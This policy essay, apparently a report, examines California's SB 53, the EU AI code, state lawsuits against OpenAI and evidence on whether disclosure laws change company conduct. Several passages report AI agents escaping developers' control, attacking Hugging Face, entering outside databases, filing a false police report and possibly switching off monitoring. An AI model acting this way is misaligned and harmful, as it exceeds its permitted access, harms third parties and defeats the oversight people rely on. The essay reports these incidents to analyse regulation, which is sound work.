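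OpenAI could also argue that the statements didn't deceive anyone in a way that mattered. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may never have thought about how the company isolates its experiments, but a business deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its computer systems would have had good reason to care. The people most at risk from an escape, such as the operators of the databases the agents entered, needn't have been customers. That may be why Bonta added the nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on what anyone believed.

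Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office called them "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That goes somewhat further than OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, because an agent can escape control without attacking anybody.

When OpenAI learned of the incidents matters at least as much as how many there were. If it knew about 20 of them when it published a reassuring post, the post looks far worse than if it discovered them all later. The state says it can't tell which is true because OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident it knows about. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state says it instead received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and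 redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* quotes four grounds from the complaint, none of which is SB 53: inadequate safety procedures, disregard for public safety, knowingly testing a dangerous product without supervision, and misleading the public.

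Bonta hasn't explained this choice, but under the older law he doesn't have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk or overcome the good-faith exception, and he can ask for a court order as well as money. SB 53's penalty is up to 400 times larger per violation, so he may also have decided that he couldn't prove OpenAI violated it.

The state is seeking court orders, the return of money that OpenAI gained unfairly, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalties would look small if a court counted one violation per incident, but courts can instead count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, in a case where the trial judge had counted more than 200,000 violations. If OpenAI had sent a misleading assurance to 100,000 Californian customers,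 and a judge counted each copy, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. Judges have wide discretion to set a lower figure, but the penalty could still depend more on how many people received the company's claims than on how many times its agents escaped.

OpenAI argued that every major AI lab has the same problem. It also told the Associated Press that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI described its own testing inaccurately, which could be true even if every rival had the same accidents.

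No court has ruled on any of this. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no new step in the case.

### Other suits over similar claims

Other plaintiffs are using the same kinds of law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't allow. Executives might check safety claims more carefully before approving them if a court could make them pay personally for false ones.

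Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought their own Unfair Competition Law case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents beyond the Hugging Face attack, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

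Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, who must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer on the basis of the staff time it had spent countering the insurer's policy. The groups may be able to make a similar argument, but they would still have to persuade a judge to freeze an industry's research, which is a much bigger request than an order to correct a misleading web page.

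### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over an OpenAI release shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated, as a precaution, as "High" in cybersecurity, a level of its Preparedness Framework that calls for extra safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, for instance by hiding what it is doing.

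OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without help. OpenAI said indirect tests and its own experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

If OpenAI was right about the model's autonomy, the result under SB 53 would depend on how a court read the framework and how reasonable OpenAI's own reading was.

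| What the court decides | Did OpenAI break its framework? | Did it make a forbidden statement by claiming to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards apply only with long-range autonomy | No | No |
| They apply to any High cyber model, but OpenAI's reading was honest and reasonable | Yes | No, because of the good-faith exception |
| They apply to any High cyber model, and OpenAI's reading was unreasonable | Yes | Yes |

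A developer that writes an ambiguous rule has a decent chance of falling in the top row and gets some protection in the middle row. Because it wrote the rule, it can also produce internal documents about what the rule was supposed to mean. California doesn't appear to have acted on the allegation.

The Federal Trade Commission takes nearly the opposite approach to ambiguity. Under its deception policy, a company is responsible for any false meaning that consumers could reasonably take from its statement. If consumers could reasonably have read OpenAI's framework as promising the safeguards for every High cyber model, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying it understood the framework differently. The commission would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is harder with a technical rule that few of them have read.

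OpenAI's reply also depended on its own assessment of the model's autonomy. Outsiders can argue about what a published sentence means, but with only ordinary access to a model, they can't repeat the developer's tests. The developer therefore decides many of the facts in such a dispute, even when the wording is clear.

### Does liability reward vague promises?

If specific promises create legal risk, a careful lawyer will want to replace them with general ones. The developer with no night staff could have described its monitoring in several ways.

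| Wording | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| "Staff watch every hacking test while it runs" | One unwatched test |
| "We monitor our hacking tests" | Evidence that many tests went unmonitored |
| "We apply monitoring appropriate to the risk" | Evidence that nobody could reasonably call the monitoring appropriate |

The incentive to be vague grows with the penalty. If a specific claim has a 2% chance of turning out to be false, and the maximum SB 53 penalty follows, the expected cost is $20,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million a year. At the $250 million in the earlier example, the expected cost is $5 million. The incentive therefore comes mainly from the general laws, which have larger potential penalties. A company might still keep the specific claim if it won enough customers or reassured enough investors.

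Nike's reaction to its defeat in 2002 supports the objection that liability discourages disclosure. The company held back its annual corporate responsibility report because of the legal risk and didn't publish another until 2005, so the public knew less about its factories, at least for a while. Large frontier developers can't respond in the same way, because SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but they can put less in those documents.

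OpenAI's experience could also discourage companies from being candid after an accident. Bonta's evidence includes the company's own reports on its monitoring failures and the number of incidents it gave his office. A rival that saw this might investigate its agents less thoroughly or describe the results more blandly. But deception law punishes false reassurances, so a company that had never claimed constant oversight would have little to fear from accurately reporting that its monitoring had failed. The law gives companies more reason to tone down their boasts than to hide their accidents, though cautious company lawyers may see legal risk in accurate accident reports too.

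Vague wording does not fully protect a developer from liability. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* in 2015 that investors can sue over a sincere opinion if the company left out facts about its basis and the omission made the opinion misleading. By that reasoning, a developer could be liable for telling investors "we believe our monitoring is appropriate" while its engineers were reporting that agents could switch the monitoring off. The suit against OpenAI should clarify how far liability for vague statements extends in California, because it concerns very general words like "robust" and "secure". If Bonta wins on those words, vague language will protect developers much less than their lawyers may have assumed.

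The EU's code of practice also limits vagueness by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers. However, a company can give the AI Office precise figures and publish only a general summary, so the code may do little to help the public hold the company to its commitments.

The frameworks offer little evidence of whether companies have become vaguer since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause the following month, which fits the objection. But the company gave competition as its reason, made the change in a policy it considers voluntary, and added new powers of outside review in April. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the act, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Such escape clauses therefore can't all be a response to the new liability. A proper test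 would count the measurable commitments in each company's framework before and after January 2026, and check whether the documents a state can enforce lost more of them than the voluntary ones.

If that test showed that companies were switching to general language, legislators could require measurable thresholds, as the EU code does. They could also extend SB 53's good-faith exception to accidental failures to follow a framework. A developer could then promise that staff would watch every test without risking a penalty if someone fell ill and missed one, but prosecutors would find it harder to punish a company that was merely careless.

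## Does writing leading developers' practices into law constrain the others?

A law that copies what the leading developers already do should require little change from them, but its defenders say it can still stop them from weakening their safety practices and force developers with weaker practices to catch up. This works only if the law copies the leaders' practices in enough detail and covers the developers that lag behind.

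### How much of existing practice the laws copy

SB 53 closely follows the structure of the companies' own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and includes related passages from SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight give conditions for halting development. SB 53 requires large developers to cover most of the same subjects, so it mainly made it compulsory to address subjects that most of the frameworks already covered.

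The text under the headings varies a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion, a framework got 0% for not mentioning the practice and up to 100% for committing to it in full detail. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

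Those scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. A more useful figure is 54%, the score of an imaginary framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve. A law that required the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore constrain every company, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the best passages came from less prominent developers. For example, G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of its compliance, although the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework.

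The table compares four practices on which most frameworks scored badly with what the two sets of rules require.

| Practice | The twelve frameworks | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical capability thresholds | Eight scored 10% or less | The developer defines its own thresholds | Risk tiers must be measurable |
| Letting outside evaluators report freely | All scored zero | No duty | Developers normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days |
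| Looking for unfamiliar risks | Nine scored zero, and the rest 10% or less | No duty | Developers must look beyond the four compulsory risks |
| A senior executive in charge of risk | Eight scored zero | The developer describes its governance | Named people must be responsible, for example a senior executive |

On these points SB 53 requires little more than the weaker frameworks already contained, while the code requires more than most companies had promised. The code may still not have changed what the leading developers do, since a company can follow a practice without promising it. Neither study compares each of the code's measures with what companies do. The influence also ran both ways. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes government rules and company practice as having evolved together.

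Even SB 53 imposes some costs on the leading developers. The law firm ZwillGen expects that some companies will have to rewrite their existing safety protocols and model cards, because the act may require more detail than they contain. For a company the size of OpenAI, these costs are small and mostly for lawyers' time.

### What the laggards have published

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a more recent comparison that includes companies without a framework. A panel of seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the index averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Reviewers chose their own weights for the evidence in each area, so small differences don't mean much.

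The table shows what five of the lower-scoring companies had published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and what had changed by mid-2026. The grade covers only safety frameworks.

| Developer | Public framework before 2026 | Change by mid-2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Version 2, with 57 new commitments | C− |
| xAI | Yes | A revision that weakened or dropped 24 commitments | D |
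| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | None, despite a promise in Seoul | Still none | D− |
| Mistral | None, despite a promise in Seoul | Still none | F |
| DeepSeek | None, and no promise | Still none | F |

The counts of commitments come from Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). He split each framework into individual commitments, traced each one to the next version, and recorded whether it had become stronger, become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, changing "will" to "may" or dropping an item from a list of things the company will test counts as weakening. The main caveat is that Anthropic's model Claude did much of the coding, including of Anthropic's own policy, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Repeated runs and runs with other Claude models mostly gave the same result on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker.

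Meta is the best evidence that the laws raised standards among developers that had been behind. Of the 49 commitments in its earlier framework, 13 became stronger, 11 became weaker or disappeared, and 25 stayed the same. The new framework added 57 commitments. The old one covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Meta now has provisions on loss of control, which SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk. Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in the index.

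The timing and content of Meta's changes are consistent with the law having caused them, but Meta's rivals already covered loss of control, so it might have added the subject anyway. A longer framework also isn't necessarily stricter. The reviewers complained that Meta didn't disclose its thresholds, gave its board no power over releases, and had retreated from its promise to stop development if it couldn't control a risk.

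xAI is the best evidence against the idea that writing leading developers' practices into law constrains the others. Its February 2025 framework committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give such experts its unredacted documents. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. xAI had released Grok 4 in July without the model card its framework promised, and the model exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

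In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, xAI slightly improved its framework, adding five commitments, strengthening three and weakening one. In June 2026 the company weakened, removed or moved 24 of its 48 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10. Zhu found no public explanation of any of these revisions. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the index, although the index's evidence may predate the June revision. The fall may partly reflect indicators on safety incidents and military use that the institute added to the 2026 edition.

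The missing explanation looks like a violation of SB 53's requirement to justify material changes within 30 days, if xAI and its affiliates have enough revenue to make it a large frontier developer and if xAI uses this document to comply. xAI could argue that the changes weren't material, but that would be hard because half of its old commitments had been weakened or dropped. xAI also signed the code's safety chapter, so it should have sent the AI Office a changelog, which the public wouldn't see.

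A duty to publish an explanation should be the easiest kind to enforce, because anyone can see whether a company has published one, but California doesn't appear to have fined xAI over it. If a company can ignore even this duty without consequences, the law won't raise standards at the companies that most need it to.

Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek still had no public framework when the institute collected its evidence. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, also has twelve. So neither law seems to have led a company without a public framework to publish one.

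Mistral may have written a framework privately. It signed the whole code, which requires one for any model in the EU's upper tier but usually lets the company share it only with the AI Office. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this requirement has changed Mistral's practices or doesn't apply to any of its models. The index's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI.

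The absence of a framework may also make Chinese companies look further behind than they are. They are bound by Chinese rules, which the institute summarized for its reviewers so that they wouldn't judge the companies only by Western publication habits. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and has some incident response procedures. The reviewers still thought leaving safety entirely to the government was far too passive for a company building highly capable models.

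There is clearer evidence of laggards in the EU's lower tier. In August 2026, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that, according to Mondaq, hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, a duty that had applied to new models for a year. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) offers a likely reason: a developer that used copyrighted or private data may prefer the penalty for not disclosing to the lawsuits that disclosure could bring. Those lawsuits can make the duty expensive for such a company, even though the summary takes little work to write.

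### Have the leaders stopped sliding back?

There is little sign so far that the laws have stopped leading developers from weakening their commitments. Of the material changes Zhu traced in existing commitments, 78% weakened or removed the commitment in revisions before January 2026, compared with 72% in later revisions. The difference is small and comes from a handful of documents, and the later group includes xAI's June revision.

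Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which dropped its general pledge to pause, accounts for much of the later weakening. Of the 69 commitments in the previous version, 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, and only 4 became stronger. The new version added 26 commitments. Anthropic moved some of its promises on security audits into the compliance framework that it publishes under SB 53. That makes them less prominent but easier to enforce, so counting every moved commitment as weakened slightly overstates the decline.

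Google DeepMind's latest revision, by contrast, strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. An earlier revision, in 2025, had removed a numerical example from the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new text referred only to "historical rates".

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Such conditions let companies with weaker safeguards lower the standards of leading developers. Suppose a leading developer promises strong safeguards once its model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, unless a similar model is already available without them. If another company then releases such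 a model for anyone to download, the developer can drop its safeguards and still follow its framework, and therefore comply with SB 53. Under the EU's code, it would have to persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable.

A company that the laws don't reach can therefore reduce what they require of the companies they do reach.

### Who escapes coverage

Brookings estimates that SB 53's main duties cover five to eight companies, and names only American ones. Developers can fall outside the laws in three main ways.

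**Some developers fall below a threshold.** The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that SB 53's compute threshold didn't capture DeepSeek's latest models. US government tests had found these models far more vulnerable than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. People can also download DeepSeek's models for free and remove whatever safeguards the models have. A well-funded startup can cross the compute threshold and still not have to write a framework if it has few sales.

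Developers can avoid some laws by staying out of a market. The AI Act covers foreign companies only if they put a model on the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its first Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, and a developer that disliked the safety rules could do the same. Europeans would lose access to the official version, but they could probably still get copies of downloadable weights. Leaving California is harder for American companies, since most have their staff or many of their customers there. A foreign developer with no office or assets in the United States could probably ignore a Californian fine.

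**They need less training compute.** Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 2.2 × 10^25 in 2028, well below California's threshold but still above the EU's. A developer can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model needs less compute of its own. It can also get better results from a finished model without adding training compute, by letting the model reason for longer or running many copies together.

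The EU can deal with some of this by placing a smaller model in the upper tier, but it must first notice the model and show that its capabilities or impact match those of the largest ones. California's officials can only recommend that the Legislature make changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal version of SB 53 would need an agency with the power to change which developers and models the law covers, because Congress would be too slow.

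Lower thresholds would close some of these gaps but would also cover many models that pose little risk. A Californian threshold of 10^25 would match the EU's. The experts who wrote the code intended it for a small number of providers, and warned that the EU threshold could eventually cover far more models unless the Commission updated it. The revenue test is easier to justify for an ordinary startup than for one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

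### Do the laws entrench the largest companies?

Other critics worry that the laws reach too far. They argue that if the leaders' practices become law, smaller rivals must pay for lawyers, paperwork and testing that the leaders have already paid for. The newsletter AI Central made this argument in September 2026 about proposals for a federal duty of care, compulsory audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. It said that the companies whose engineering had failed were largely writing the response, and that the costs would fall hardest on their weaker competitors.

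The basic point is sound because compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Suppose a framework, its reports and the staff to maintain them cost $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales, 0.4% for one with $500 million and 4% for one with $50 million. These figures are invented, and AI Central gives no estimate.

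SB 53's defenders can reply that its thresholds exempt the third company from most of this cost. The company would have only the act's basic duties, and only if it had started training a model above the compute threshold. This reply is weaker for the EU, which has no revenue test, though its code lets smaller firms report in less detail. The laws could still discourage a company from growing past $500 million in revenue, but a cost of 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to stop it.

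Developers of open models such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek could host evaluators during training, because they control their models until release. AI Central also argues that open developers can't host evaluators because no central organisation controls the model, but that lack of control begins only at release, when anybody can run a copy. Open developers have a better complaint about duties that continue after release, such as monitoring how people use a model or withdrawing it.

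Companies' positions on AI laws seem to depend at least as much on how close they already are to the proposed rules as on their size. If the laws mainly protected large companies from small ones, the largest should favour them, but Meta, one of the richest, lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). xAI took no public position on SB 53, while Anthropic, which had less revenue than Meta but stronger published commitments, supported it. OpenAI dropped its opposition to four Californian AI bills only in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies with the strongest practices could also want the law to impose costs on rivals of any size, which would fit the same pattern.

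The entrenchment objection would become stronger if legislators removed the revenue test to catch well-funded startups. They could limit this effect by setting a threshold for training spending instead. Compliance costs of $2 million would add 1% to the training budget of a startup that spends $200 million on a model, while a university or small firm adapting somebody else's model would stay exempt.

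## Do disclosure laws change what companies do?

A developer can rewrite its published framework without changing how its staff test a model. Social scientists were studying this kind of gap decades before the first AI laws, and they have suggested several ways a law can lead companies to produce documents but change little else. Studies of mandatory disclosure by restaurants, factories and employers have found mixed results.

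### Why a law might change only the paperwork

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman examined why the public often goes quiet about an issue once government regulates it. He distinguished people's interest in tangible benefits, such as lower prices, from their interest in symbols that a threat is under control, which a law can provide without the tangible benefits.

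In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) argued that Americans would protest if gas and electricity companies raised their prices whenever they pleased, but that few protest when a state commission approves the same increases. He thought regulation was most likely to reassure people in this way when the issue was complicated and the public was anxious, because people then want to believe they are protected and can't easily check. He had similar doubts about pollution laws, which often lacked a clear commitment of money or will to enforce them. He didn't think politicians were necessarily lying, since the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them.

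Frontier AI meets both of Edelman's conditions. A worried voter can see that a developer has published a safety framework, but can't tell whether its threshold for help with biological weapons is strict. By Edelman's account, the public should then have calmed down, but in California it didn't. Less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Governor Newsom asked his agencies how to tighten it, although he might not have done so without the attacks by AI agents that summer.

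Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) explains why organisations adopt rules that their staff don't follow. Outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have certain policies and departments, so having them brings legitimacy and resources. If the rules get in the way of the work, the organisation can keep them on paper and let staff work around them, a practice called decoupling. Organisations that do this also tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies often prefer not to look.

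Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where results are hard to measure, as in schools and hospitals, and the safety of an AI model is at least as hard to measure. A developer could have an approved procedure for deciding whether a model is safe while managers facing a deadline actually decide. Meyer and Rowan didn't regard decoupling as fraud, because staff who believe in a policy often try to make things work informally. A developer's safety researchers might therefore do careful work that its framework doesn't describe.

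Bromley and Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that another gap, between practice and result, had become more common and more important. An organisation can follow its policy and still not achieve what the policy is for. A developer might run every biology test in its framework and still not know whether its model is dangerous, as Anthropic has found. SB 53 tries to close the gap between policy and practice by requiring large developers to follow their frameworks, but it doesn't address the gap between practice and result.

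Bromley and Powell expected organisations with this second problem to grow more complex, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026 look a little like constant reform, but rapid changes in the technology would also explain them.

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American companies responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without spelling out what compliance required, so companies created policies and complaint procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance. Companies therefore helped define the law that was supposed to constrain them. In a review of the book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identified three factors that encourage this: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries,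 such as lawyers who advise companies on compliance. All three are present in frontier AI. Developers invented safety frameworks before SB 53 made them compulsory, and under the EU's code the meaning of "state-of-the-art" depends partly on what the industry accepts.

A company can also do more than it promises. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied community policing at American police agencies. Agencies that practised it more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where they faced competing pressures and needed flexibility. Desai argues that an organisation may avoid writing down a practice so that it can drop it later. A developer that tests its models for six weeks might promise four for the same reason, and SB 53 gives it more reason to do so by making the promise enforceable. Comparisons of published frameworks may therefore understate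 what the more careful companies do.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit every year, post the results online, and notify job applicants that they use such a tool.

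The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate discrimination. The city's law only requires employers to report the ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for these documents by 155 students in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a keen job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell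 University graduates, so we can infer little from it about shops or warehouses.

These numbers don't show that most employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can count the companies that comply but can't tell whether the others are violating the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

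The published audits also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. That could be rational, because *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a poor ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

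One employer did change its conduct. It told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This would have helped applicants only if the people who replaced the software were less biased, which nobody measured.

Official enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. When the department checked 32 published audits, it found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement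 workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

SB 53 leaves companies less room to decide whether it covers them, because compute and revenue are easier to establish than how much weight a manager gives a score. If a company is known to exceed both thresholds, a missing framework is good evidence of a violation. Incident reporting has a problem much more like New York's, because the developer judges whether a case of deception counts and the public can't request the reports. If California announced that it had received no reports this year, outsiders couldn't tell whether developers had avoided incidents, failed to notice them or decided they didn't count.

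### Disclosure that changed conduct

Other disclosure laws have worked better. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades based on government inspections. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

The finding on illness hasn't held up. Daniel Ho and colleagues showed in 2019 that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so hospital admissions would have fallen anyway. They found the same drop in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Their result differed from the earlier study's mainly because they used better data and a better comparison group. The restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the improvement in public health is unproven.

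The US Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in 1989 when the government published the first figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade.

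Some of that fall came from changes in how factories estimated or classified their waste, rather than from real reductions. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later found that the reductions companies reported didn't always match what government air monitors measured. Other environmental rules also became stricter at the time, so the inventory doesn't explain the whole decline.

The strongest evidence comes from drinking water. A 1996 US law required water suppliers to report contaminants and violations to their customers every year. Larger suppliers had to mail the reports, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut larger suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households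 usually can't switch water supplier, so the pressure probably came through complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment.

| Law | What people could see | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | An inspector's grade in the window | Diners | Scores rose; the effect on illness is disputed |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical released by each factory | Investors, neighbours, journalists | Reported releases fell by nearly half, partly on paper |
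| Massachusetts water reports | Violations of fixed limits, by mail | Households and local politicians | Larger suppliers' violations fell by 30% to 44% |
| New York City hiring audits | Bias ratios, if the employer posted them | Applicants who found them | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit |
| SB 53 | Frameworks and summaries that each developer words itself | Business customers, researchers, prosecutors | Unknown |

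In the three more successful cases, people could easily get a simple fact and compare it with a fixed standard or with other companies, and they had some way to make the company care. Outside inspection helped but wasn't essential, since factories estimated their own releases. But self-reporting made it easier for factories to improve the figures without reducing the pollution.

SB 53 could put pressure on developers through their customers, because a bank choosing between two AI agents can read both developers' reports and use them to decide. But the reports are hard to compare. One developer might describe its tests in 200 pages and another in 20, with different thresholds and different definitions of a serious failure. A few standard figures would help, such as the number of days outside testers had with the model before release. Developers might then give testers more days but less access,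 so the standard would have to define both.

### Why developers changed course in 2026

Frontier developers made several costly changes in 2026. The table gives the most likely reason for each of the main ones, and for a change Anthropic made just before SB 53 took effect. Most of the evidence about motives comes from the companies themselves.

| Change | Likeliest prompt | Did SB 53 or the EU AI Act require it? |
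|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a compliance framework, December 2025 | Law, by its own account | Yes, SB 53 |
| Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause, February | Competitors, by its own account | No |
| Anthropic suspends access to its newest models, June | Law, but export controls rather than an AI law | No |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | Incident | Not expressly |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training, August | Incident | Not expressly |
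| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, September | Incident, by its own account | Not expressly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Company standards, by its own account | Possibly |
| OpenAI and Anthropic promise to embed outside evaluators, September | Company policy, under public pressure | No |

**The August pauses** came soon after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models.

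SB 53 took effect in January, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have announced any training pauses in the six months before the July attack. In the eleven weeks after it, OpenAI announced two and Anthropic one. The attack explains these pauses better than SB 53 does, since the law's requirements didn't change in July. EU enforcement could also have contributed, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers in early August, which gave companies that expected questions from the AI Office another reason to look careful.

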